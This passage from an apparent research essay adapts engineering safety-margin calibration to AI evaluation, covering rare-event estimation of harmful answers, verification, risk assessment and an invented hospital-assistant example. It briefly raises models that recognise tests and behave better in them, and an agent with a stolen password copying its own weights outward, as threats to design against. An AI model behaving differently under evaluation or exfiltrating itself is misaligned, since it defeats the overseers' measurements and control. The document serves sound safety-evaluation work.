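| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
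| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single-answer test would thus have missed most of the requests that can produce harm. The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-sample results, but this comparison is imprecise for rare failures. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated probability of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

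Rewording a request changed the results far more than sampling error did. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request. For Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 1 in 5. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

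The method also requires the model's weights, the internal values that developers of closed models keep secret, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate is too low, and the samples contain no sign of the error.

Angell and colleagues did not test models that reason at length or act over many steps. Rare failures matter even more for agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt. It considers a deployment in which a billion people run agents at once. If each run has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails.

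Other researchers hold the model's answers fixed and treat the inputs as random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tiny models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, in cases where that probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

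Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that make the event likely, performed best. The main alternative splits the model's internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observed states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the event.

The ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, and the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

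Parulekar and Liu proposed a third approach, which splits a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The computer starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the event, generates similar states around them and repeats the process. Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the estimate. Their method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from one event to another, and some of its estimates were far too low.

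The recombination method's bias is the easiest of these faults to tolerate when setting a safety margin, because an overestimate makes the margin wider than necessary, while an estimate of zero suggests that the system needs no margin. None of this work shows how the methods would perform on a frontier model, because researchers cannot check estimates for such a model against billions of runs.

### Forecasting from a small test to a full deployment

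Testers may have only a few hundred queries to forecast how a model will behave when users send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this forecast with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then look only at the queries with the highest probabilities, which usually account for most of the risk.

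The method assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold step multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds. Two more steps give 9.2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4.1, and e^(−4.1) is about 1.7%. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

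Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution.

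Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

Both studies assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Attackers who adapt their queries and users who find new uses for a model break this assumption. A model that recognises tests could also behave differently in them. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go well beyond their evidence.

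### Proving that small changes do no harm

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In neural network verification, the analyst specifies a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by less than 1% in each pixel, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for all of them.

Many networks are built from units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. In exact verification, the network reduces to linear arithmetic once the analyst knows which units are on and which are off. In the worst case, the analyst must check every combination, about a billion for 30 undecided units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

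Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit and pass the ranges forward through the network. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose two units always output the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, so the true result is always zero. The simplest method tracks each range separately, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, until the method can no longer prove things that are true.

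Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and uses the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change to the input smaller than r can alter it:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the reliability index β for a failure probability of 1 − p, so the guarantee is a distance measured in the same units as β and scaled by the noise.

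Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and all 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9993, which corresponds to a β of 3.2 and gives r = 0.80. Using 100,000 copies would take ten times the computation and raise r only to about 0.95. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.80 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by 0.2% of its range.

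Smoothing works on networks of any size because it only requires running them. But its guarantee covers the smoothed system, not the original network, and applies to numerical changes to the input rather than changes in meaning. A paraphrase can replace every word of a request, so neither smoothing nor verification of small changes would have ruled out the jump from 1 in a million to 1 in 5.

### Proving that risk stays below a limit

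Robots and self-driving cars raise a larger version of the problem, because their inputs include roads, weather and other people. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, compare three ways to establish that such systems are safe. Testing in simulation is practical but may underestimate the risk. Proving safety in every possible situation is ideal, but existing methods take too long and are too conservative for complex systems. He and colleagues favour a proof that the average risk stays below a set limit:

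E[f(x)] < θ

x is a situation the system might meet, and f(x) is 1 if the system is unsafe in it and 0 otherwise. The average takes into account how often each situation occurs, and θ is the limit, such as one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects. A developer could prove a loose limit first and then tighten it as the system improves.

This is the kind of statement a calibration needs, but it depends on knowing how often each situation occurs. If every event's probability in the simulator is within δ of its real probability, the real risk can still exceed the simulated risk by as much as δ. If a developer proves a risk below 1 in 100,000 in a simulator with a δ of 1%, the real risk is only guaranteed to be below about 1 in 100, which is about 100 times the robot's limit. A proof of very low risk therefore needs either an extremely accurate simulator or evidence that its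 errors do not involve dangerous situations.

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, a name that Dalrymple and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply similar reasoning to advanced AI in general. They have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

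Supporters argue that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable, so they need not verify whatever systems they happen to have. An untrusted AI could also submit a proof with each design it produces. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it with little computation.

The main objection is that such a proof covers only a model of the world. Suppose an AI agent sends ordinary requests to other companies' servers. To prove that these requests never trigger an unknown fault, the model would have to include the software on all of those servers. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, the model would have to include far more of human biology than anyone understands.

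Some supporters reply that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, but those laws do not give engineers a model they can compute. Engineers use approximations made for particular purposes, and errors in those approximations can make a proof's conclusions false in the real world. Guaranteed safety is therefore most plausible in environments that people built and can describe completely, such as computer chips and some software.

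### Cheaper proofs about ordinary software

Even in that area, proofs have taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI systems are getting better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so such proofs should take people much less work.

A proof that takes little work to produce may still establish much less than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel should do. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size would not cover larger inputs or show that the program gives correct answers. Even if an AI system writes every step of a proof, people have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they need.

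Proofs about software that take little effort do not lead directly to proofs about a language model's behaviour. Programmers can state precisely that a program must not read outside its own memory, but nobody has a comparable mathematical definition of "helps someone build a weapon". A model's billions of learned values also contain no separate component that handles requests for such help.

Developers can still use software proofs to contain a model. A small program could check each dose the hospital assistant recommends and block any above the maximum on the label. Engineers could prove that this program works without proving anything about the assistant. The proof would cover only doses that pass through the program as numbers, so the hospital would also have to stop the assistant from giving doses in free text. The proof also would not help if the label were wrong or the patient needed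 less than the maximum.

### Combining expert judgements

Some feared failures are too rare to count and too vague to define mathematically. For these, probabilistic risk assessment may be the only method that gives a numerical estimate. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use it to trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and combine those probabilities.

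Probabilistic risk assessment is harder to apply to AI than to a power grid. An engineer can assess a grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and that an AI system can find new ways to fail. They ask assessors to trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society and to record the evidence and assumptions for each path. Assessors choose broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

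Even modest uncertainty about each step compounds. Suppose harm requires four steps, and experts put the probability of each between 3% and 30%. The overall probability is about 1 in 1.2 million if every step is at the low end, and about 1 in 120, or 10,000 times higher, if every step is at the high end. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range shrinks to a factor of about 100. But experts who share the same assumptions will probably make similar errors, so the wider range is safer to use.

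*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends risk models that allow for links between steps and structured methods for questioning experts. It also warns that most published estimates cover only an AI model's capabilities. A capability score should be one input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and what defences they meet.

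A good risk assessment identifies which of its numbers rest on judgement, as the 1980 team did with its 0.20 for live loads. But there is no record of loss of control to check estimates against, so careful documentation can make an estimate easier to dispute without making it accurate.

### Which analysis a margin can be fitted to

A useful standard of accuracy is JCSS's limit for approximate methods, which may overstate β by at most 5% of the target. If the calculated failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the true probability may then be about twice that.

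Plain testing can meet that standard for common failures. Once testers have seen six failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about twice the estimated rate. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, seeing six failures takes about 60,000 independent runs, or three million for a reference set of 50 systems. At a cent per short answer, those runs would cost $30,000. A standards body could easily afford that, but it would also need a reliable way to grade the answers.

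The other methods suit different roles:

| Method | Result | Main weakness | Role in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain testing | Failure probability with a confidence bound | Number of runs needed | Standard for failures down to about 1 in 10,000, or rarer if runs are cheap |
| Importance sampling | Probability for a given question | Can miss some kinds of failure | Standard for rarer failures, after checks against plain testing |
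| Extreme-value forecasts | Worst query in a larger deployment | Often wrong by a factor of ten or more | Supplement, with an allowance for error |
| Network verification and smoothing | Size of change that cannot alter an answer | Ignores changes in meaning | Standard for robustness to small changes |
| Provable probabilistic safety | Upper limit on average risk | Accuracy of the simulator | Standard for narrow, well-understood settings |
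| Proofs about software | A property that always holds | Says nothing about the model inside | Separate requirement that needs no margin |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A broad range of probabilities | Expert judgement | Last resort for failures nobody can count |

A committee can use more than one of these methods for the same system. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. For the hospital assistant, the committee could require a proved dose limit and use test results to set a margin for other bad advice.

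Choosing a rigorous analysis is harder for k, which multiplies the error in a capability score. Testing can measure how often a model produces a harmful answer, but the limit T is the capability at which serious harm in the world becomes too likely, and connecting the two still requires a risk assessment with wide uncertainty bands. The committee could therefore calibrate k with some confidence against failures it can count, but its margin for catastrophic misuse or loss of control would rest mainly on expert judgement.

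## Fitting the margin and testing the fit: a worked example for AI

Nuclear engineers designing for earthquakes have few failures to learn from. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the direct effects of earthquake shaking have never caused a major nuclear accident. (A tsunami caused the one at Fukushima.) Engineers can still estimate the yearly chance of core damage with a full seismic risk assessment, which covers earthquakes of every plausible size and the many ways they could disable a plant. Talaat and Coman explain in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Design Using Seismic Margins* (2025) that this takes considerably more effort than a simple margin check. Engineers have therefore worked out formulas that connect the margin check to the full assessment, and an AI standards body could borrow much of the method.

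### The quick check for a nuclear plant

The idea dates from the same time as the shared load factors for buildings. *Seismic Safety Margins Research Program Load Combination Project* (Chou, Mensing and colleagues, January 1980) proposed a similar scheme for nuclear plants, and Allin Cornell worked on both the building and nuclear projects. Specialists would start from a risk target for the whole plant and derive a target for each component. Designers would then look up load factors in a table that listed them by failure probability.

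The margin check came a few years later. It uses a component's seismic capacity, the ground acceleration at which the component fails. Nobody knows this exactly, so engineers give it a lognormal distribution with a median, A_m. They then calculate a much lower acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 5%. They call this the capacity with high confidence of low probability of failure, or HCLPF. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the formula in NRC's *Guidance on Performing a Seismic Margin Assessment* (2012):

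HCLPF = A_m × exp(−1.65 × (β_R + β_U))

In these nuclear formulas β is not the reliability index. β_R is the spread in the logarithm of capacity that comes from natural randomness, and β_U is the spread that comes from imperfect models and data. Engineers often combine them into a single spread, β_C = √(β_R² + β_U²), and use an approximation:

HCLPF ≈ A_m × exp(−2.33 × β_C)

The 2.33 appears because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its centre. In an IAEA example, the median capacity is 0.7 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), β_R is 0.3 and β_U is 0.4, so β_C is 0.5. Both formulas give an HCLPF of about 0.22 g, less than a third of the median.

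An engineer can also estimate the HCLPF directly with conservative design rules, without working out the whole distribution, and then use the formula to calculate the median capacity. With a typical β_C of 0.3 for a whole plant, the median capacity is about twice the HCLPF. The value of 0.3 was originally a suggestion, but the IAEA later compared it with full risk assessments of 18 American plants and found it representative. The constant in a simple rule for AI margins would also need to be checked against many full analyses.

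Engineers tried the margin methods at three plants before the NRC accepted them for a national review. About two-thirds of the operating plants then used a version developed by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. Two plants used the NRC's version, and the rest did a full seismic risk assessment.

### A design factor fitted to the hazard

An HCLPF becomes a failure frequency once engineers know how often strong shaking occurs. They summarise this with A_R, the factor by which ground motion grows when it becomes ten times rarer. If A_R is 2, the motion that a site exceeds once in 100,000 years is twice as strong as the one it exceeds once in 10,000 years. The annual failure frequency is then

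H × exp(½ (Kβ)² − 2.33 Kβ), where K = 1 / log₁₀(A_R)

H is the yearly chance that shaking exceeds the HCLPF, and β is the combined spread.

Suppose a plant's design earthquake has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and the regulator wants failures to be ten times rarer than that. With a β of 0.3, the HCLPF must be 1.15 times the design earthquake if A_R is 2, and 2.14 times if A_R is 4. The IAEA replaces this calculation with a straight line that runs from 1.0 at an A_R of 1.6 to 3.0 at an A_R of 5.6. The line gives 1.2 and 2.2, which are within about 5% of the full formula and slightly on the safe side.

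For new plants, engineers put the correction into the design earthquake itself. The nuclear standard ASCE 43-05 contains a design factor that the regulator adopted in NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007):

design factor = 0.6 × A_R^0.8, but at least 1

The engineer multiplies the 1-in-10,000-year ground motion by this factor. The target is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a component begins to deform significantly and permanently. The next table applies the frequency formula with a β of 0.4, assuming a 1% chance of failure at the design motion.

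| A_R | Design factor | Failures per 100,000 years without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 2.7 | 0.98 |

One short formula thus brings very different sites close to the same target. Above an A_R of 4.2, however, the formula's assumption about the hazard no longer holds, and the NRC accepts 45% of the 1-in-100,000-year motion instead.

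The rule also relies on a second condition, that the chance of failure stays below about 10% at 150% of the design motion. Without it, a plant with a good HCLPF could still have a cliff edge, where slightly stronger motion makes failure much more likely. Talaat and Coman show that, for a fixed HCLPF, plants with a smaller β fail more often because their median capacity is closer to the HCLPF. At an A_R of 2, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the failure frequency by almost half. An AI committee should likewise ask how quickly a system gets worse just beyond the test conditions.

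A later edition of the standard, ASCE 43-19, starts from the rarer 1-in-100,000-year motion and scales it down. If the design motion stays the same, the factor varies only from 0.52 to 0.45 as A_R goes from 2 to 4, instead of from 1.04 to 1.82. A factor changes less from case to case when the quantity it multiplies is close to the target. For AI, this is a reason to choose a simple test that resembles real use.

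The nuclear rule has a weakness that an AI committee should avoid. It targets the mean failure frequency. Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019) point out in *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* that this gives engineers no explicit reward for reducing their uncertainty. Cruder methods sometimes even lead to a lower design motion. They would target the 84th percentile of the failure frequency instead. Under their formula, an engineer who reduced β_U to 0.1 below the standard's benchmark could lower the design motion by about 10%.

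### An invented calibration for hospital assistants

The numbers in this example are invented. A standards body wants a quick check for AI assistants that answer questions in hospitals, and it allows at most one harmful answer in 200, or 50 in 10,000.

In the cheap check, testers ask an assistant 20,000 standard questions and an AI judge grades the answers. This costs $200. Testers add one to the number of harmful answers before dividing by 20,000, because an estimate of zero would have no logarithm. The costly analysis uses questions from real hospitals in many wordings, and clinicians grade the answers. It costs $200,000 per system.

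The body runs both on ten reference systems built on four families of AI models, A to D. For each system it calculates

e = log₁₀(costly estimate / cheap estimate)

An e of 1 means that the real rate of harmful answers is ten times the simple check's estimate. The table gives both estimates in harmful answers per 10,000.

| System | Cheap estimate | Costly estimate | Costly / cheap | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
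| A1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| A2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| A3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B2 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| B3 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| C1 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.80 |
| C2 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| D1 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| D2 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

The mean of e, m, is 0, so the cheap check is right on average. The standard deviation, s, is 0.5, which means that it is typically off by a factor of about three in either direction. The margin is

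margin = 10^(m + k × s), where k = t × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reference systems and t is the one-sided Student t value for n − 1 degrees of freedom. Statisticians use t instead of a bell-curve multiplier when they estimate the spread from a small sample. The square root allows for the error in m, since the body is predicting the result for one new system.

For ten systems and 95% confidence, t is 1.83 and k is 1.92, which gives a margin of 10^0.96, or about 9. A new assistant passes if 9 times its simple estimate is at most 50 in 10,000, so the highest passing estimate is about 5.5 in 10,000. Six of the ten reference systems would pass.

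Taking logarithms gives this the same form as the earlier capability rule, which compares a measured value plus k standard deviations to a limit. Now k comes from data and a chosen confidence level. Better testing also reduces the required margin. A simple check with half the spread would need a margin of only 3.

### Why a strict target needs many reference systems

The margin depends heavily on how many systems the body has analysed and how sure it wants to be. The next table keeps m at 0 and s at 0.5. The passing rates are the highest simple estimates that satisfy the limit of 1 in 200.

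| Reference systems | Margin at 95% | Passing rate | Margin at 99.9% | Passing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1 in 2,900 | 8,500 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 | 9 | 1 in 1,800 | 180 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 in 1,500 | 53 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Unlimited | 6.6 | 1 in 1,300 | 35 | 1 in 7,000 |

With five reference systems and 99.9% confidence, an assistant's measured rate of harmful answers would have to be below one in 1.7 million to prove that its true rate is below one in 200. No assistant could meet this requirement on a test of 20,000 questions. A longer test would not help much, because an AI judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 100,000 would make every system fail, even one that gave no harmful answers.

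The margin is so large because five systems are too few to estimate the spread well. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 2.4 times the measured one, compared with 1.3 times for 30 systems. The formula multiplies this uncertainty by a large t value and then raises ten to the result.

Data from more systems would solve only part of the problem, because the formula also assumes that e follows a bell curve. Suppose e has the same standard deviation of 0.5 but follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. With unlimited data, the 95% margin would fall from 6.6 to 4.8, while the 99.9% margin would rise from 35 to about 890. Thirty systems would rarely be enough to distinguish the two curves. The 99.9% margin changes much more because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data, while the 95% margin depends mainly on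 errors of a size the body has seen.

A rare type of system could cause the same problem. If 1 in 50 assistants had a flaw that the cheap check could not detect, a reference set of 30 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them. The calculated 99.9% margin would then be wrong for 2% of new systems, which is 20 times the intended 0.1%.

Nuclear regulators do not demand this much confidence in a failure frequency. The IAEA describes a requirement of 99% as prohibitive for design. Most countries use the mean estimate, which for nuclear plants typically corresponds to 70–85% confidence.

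Cost limits the reference set too. Ten rigorous analyses cost $2 million, and each later system that passes the cheap check saves about $200,000. If 60% pass, the body recovers its costs after about 17 later systems. With 30 reference systems and the same pass rate, it would need 50 later systems. That many is realistic for hospital assistants, which many companies can build on a few base models, but much less so for frontier models, which few companies develop.

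### Reference systems that are related

The simple check overstates the harm from all three systems in family A and badly understates it for both in family C, so the ten assistants should not be treated as independent observations. Assistants built on the same base model probably share its weaknesses, including those that a standard list of questions misses.

A cautious body would average e within each family and count each family once. That leaves four observations with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The 95% margin rises from 9 to about 30, and the 99.9% margin rises to 1.8 million. Thirty may be too strict, because four families give a poor estimate of how much families differ. But 9 is too low if the next assistant comes from a new family. Testing ten more systems from family A would hardly help.

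Nuclear analysts make a similar simplification for earthquakes, which shake every component at once. According to the IAEA, they have traditionally treated strongly correlated failures as a single failure and weakly correlated ones as independent.

The body should therefore choose a varied reference set. Five assistants from five model families are more informative than 20 from one. Using different base models matters most, but shared training data can also make systems from separate companies fail alike.

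### Testing the margin on families left out of the fit

A margin will usually perform well on the systems used to set it. For a fairer test, the body can leave out a whole family, fit the margin to the others, and check whether it would have been large enough for the missing family. The body can do this four times with the same data.

| Family left out | 95% margin from the other families | Largest margin the missing family needed |
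|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 |
| B | 16 | 1.6 |
| C | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| D | 14 | 1.25 |

The margin is too small for both systems in family C. That is two systems in ten, although a 95% margin should be too small for only one in 20. Two systems from one family are weak evidence of how often the margin is too small, but they show the risk of applying it to a new family. Leaving out one system at a time would have made the problem look smaller. If only C1 is left out, C2 from the same family remains in the fit, and the margin is 5.9, just below the 6.3 required for C1.

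The most important result to count is an unsafe pass, meaning a system that passes the simple check but fails the rigorous analysis. None of the ten assistants is an unsafe pass, but none could have been, because even the worst is well within the limit of 50 in 10,000. A reference set needs some systems that fail the rigorous analysis. The body can also repeat the count with stricter limits. At a limit of 5 in 10,000, the margin of 3.2 would have passed C1, whose simple estimate is 1, even though its rigorous estimate of 6.3 exceeds the limit.

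The body should report unsafe passes as a share of the systems that pass, because the 95% applies to a new system chosen at random, and systems that pass are selected for their low estimates. In the example, the simple check's two lowest estimates are for systems in family C, where it misses the most harm. Systems with misleadingly good scores are therefore likely to be over-represented among those that pass.

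An average over all uses can also hide a dangerous use. Suppose 90% of the test cases are general questions, where the margin is too small 1% of the time, and 10% are about children's doses, where it is too small 30% of the time. The overall figure is 3.9%, which seems to meet the 5% target. The body could publish results for each use and require every use to meet the target, much like Sørensen's minimum β for each failure mode. Or it could set a separate margin for children's doses.

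The fit should also penalise unsafe errors more than wasteful ones. Applying the least-squares fit used for buildings to e would give a margin of 10^m, which is 1 in this example, and about half of all new systems would be worse than the margin allowed for. If a shortfall is w times as bad as an equal excess, with both measured in powers of ten, the best margin is the one with confidence w / (w + 1). Choosing 95% therefore implies that a shortfall is 19 times as bad as an equal excess, and choosing 99.9% implies 999 times. A standards body could debate these ratios more easily than a value of k.

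Proving that the margin works takes more systems than fitting it. To show with 95% confidence that a margin is too small for fewer than 5% of systems, the body would need to test 59 new, independent systems and find no shortfalls. For a 99.9% margin, it would need about 3,000, so nobody could verify such a margin for frontier models.

Outsiders should also check the work. The NRC commissioned a separate evaluation of ASCE 43-05, *Evaluation of the Seismic Design Criteria in ASCE/SEI Standard 43-05* (Braverman, Xu and colleagues, 2007), which came out in the same month as the NRC's guide. Ellingwood was one of the evaluators.

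### Errors in the costly analysis

So far the example has treated the rigorous estimate as exact. If that estimate has random errors, they increase s and make the margin wider than necessary. For example, if the rigorous analysis has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, the simple check accounts for only 0.46 of the observed 0.50, and the margin should be 7.6 instead of 9.

Errors that affect every system equally are more dangerous because they do not show up in s. If the clinicians overlook half of all harmful answers, every rigorous estimate is half what it should be, and the margin should be 18. The margin would also be too small if the rigorous analysis used the same AI judge as the simple check, because both would miss the same harmful answers and so agree too closely. The body should therefore use different questions and graders for the two methods, and have a second team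 repeat some of the rigorous analyses.

The nuclear method is subject to large errors of this kind. The IAEA notes that the 5% and 95% bounds on how often ground motion at a site exceeds a given level are commonly one to two orders of magnitude apart. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on the scale of e, about as large as the error of the simple check in the invented example. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that for a typical site in the central or eastern United States, the 84th percentile of the failure probability is 2.7 to 4.5 times the median. An AI committee should publish a similar range for its rigorous estimates, so that users of the margin know how uncertain those estimates are.

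### When to require the full analysis

An assistant that fails the quick check need not be rejected. Four of the ten assistants have quick estimates above 5.5 in 10,000, but the full analysis puts all four well within the limit. Their developers should be able to pay for the full analysis and use its result. A wide margin then adds expense and delay but doesn't keep a safe system off the market.

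The NRC used a similar rule after the Fukushima accident. Plants recalculated their earthquake hazard with current methods and compared it with the earthquake they had been designed for. If the new hazard was greater, they had to do further work, which could include a detailed risk evaluation, according to NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment*. NS Energy reported that, after reviewing 60 sites east of the Rocky Mountains, the NRC listed 21 plants for the detailed evaluation and had yet to decide about another 23 sites. Both groups had until December 2014 to finish a faster review of essential cooling equipment. An AI regulator could similarly require temporary safeguards while a developer completes the full analysis.

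The NRC also became stricter about which quick check it would accept. Its 2012 guidance rejected the Electric Power Research Institute's method, even though most plants had used it in the earlier review. That method examines two ways of shutting a plant down safely, but the NRC now wanted the check to cover the sequences of failures that lead to core damage or a large release of radioactivity. A margin that is good enough for one decision may therefore be unsuitable for another.

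For the hospital assistants, the standards body could require the full analysis in any of these cases:

- The cheap estimate multiplied by the margin is above the limit.
- The assistant uses a model family that is missing from the reference set.
- The hospital plans a use that the reference set does not cover, or one where the held-out test went badly.
- A harmful answer could do much more damage than the limit of 1 in 200 assumes.
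- The body selects the assistant at random from those that passed.

Of the methods on this list, only random selection can discover unsafe passes among ordinary systems. If 60 assistants pass in a year and the body analyses one in ten, it gains six new reference systems for $1.2 million. It could charge all developers a small fee so that those selected do not pay the whole cost.

Some hazards do not fit a margin of this kind. For a few events, such as certain aircraft crashes, the IAEA assigns no annual frequency. Instead, the regulator specifies the crash and what the plant must achieve, such as keeping the containment intact and one set of safety systems working. An AI regulator could treat failures without a credible rate the same way. It might specify that an agent has obtained an administrator's password and require the developer to show that the agent still cannot copy its own weights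 to an outside server.

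## When someone chooses the conditions: attackers, gaming and models that detect tests

The margin for hospital assistants allows for errors in a test, but it also depends on hospital staff asking their usual questions. Calibration always requires some assumption about the conditions a system will face. An engineer can treat next year's strongest gust as a draw from a distribution because the gust does not depend on which wall is weakest, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest wall. AI developers can also influence the conditions by choosing which version of a system to submit, as can a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

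### Random loads and chosen loads

Suppose an AI system fails once in 100,000 tries on average. By the formula for repeated uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% in 100,000 independent tries and 95% in 300,000. A person asking ten questions a day would take 27 years to make 100,000 tries, while a program sending slightly more than one a second would take a day.

More tries also produce more extreme loads. The next table assumes that each try puts a random load on the system, drawn from a bell curve. Both results are in standard deviations above the mean.

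| Tries | Expected highest load | Margin with a 95% chance of covering every try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 6.5 |

Going from a thousand tries to a million raises the required margin from 3.9 to 5.3. A committee could accept that increase, provided the bell curve is still accurate that far from the mean.

An attacker who can choose the load can reach extreme values without waiting for them to occur by chance. Suppose the load is the sum of 10,000 small features of a request, each of which adds or subtracts one point at random. The standard deviation is then 100 points, and the highest load in a million random requests is about 490. An attacker who controls only 500 of the features, and makes each of them add a point, reaches about 500 with a single request. One who controls all of them reaches 10,000 points, or 100 standard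 deviations, and a margin wide enough to cover that would make the system useless.

A committee can still calibrate against attacks it knows by listing the methods, setting a number of tries for each, running them all on the reference set and fitting the margin to the worst results. The margin then covers those methods up to that number of tries, but not a new kind of attack, because the reference set contains no information about how far such an attack would raise the load.

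*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes the same requirement for high-reliability engineers, who have to know exactly which conditions a device will face, including any adversaries. A reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacks. The author replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail most of the time in cold rain. On this view, language models may be reliable in familiar situations, but nobody has yet built one that attackers cannot manipulate. Both points seem right, so a narrow guarantee is worth having but should state which attacks it covers.

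### Designing a building for an attack

Structural engineers do design for deliberate attack, even though they cannot estimate how often it will happen. One method is to keep the attacker away. Planners assume a bomb of a certain size and use barriers to hold vehicles at a set stand-off distance. The pressure on the wall depends roughly on

Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance and W is the size of the charge. Doubling the distance therefore lets the same wall withstand about eight times the charge. The protection holds only while the barriers work and the bomb is no larger than the planners assumed.

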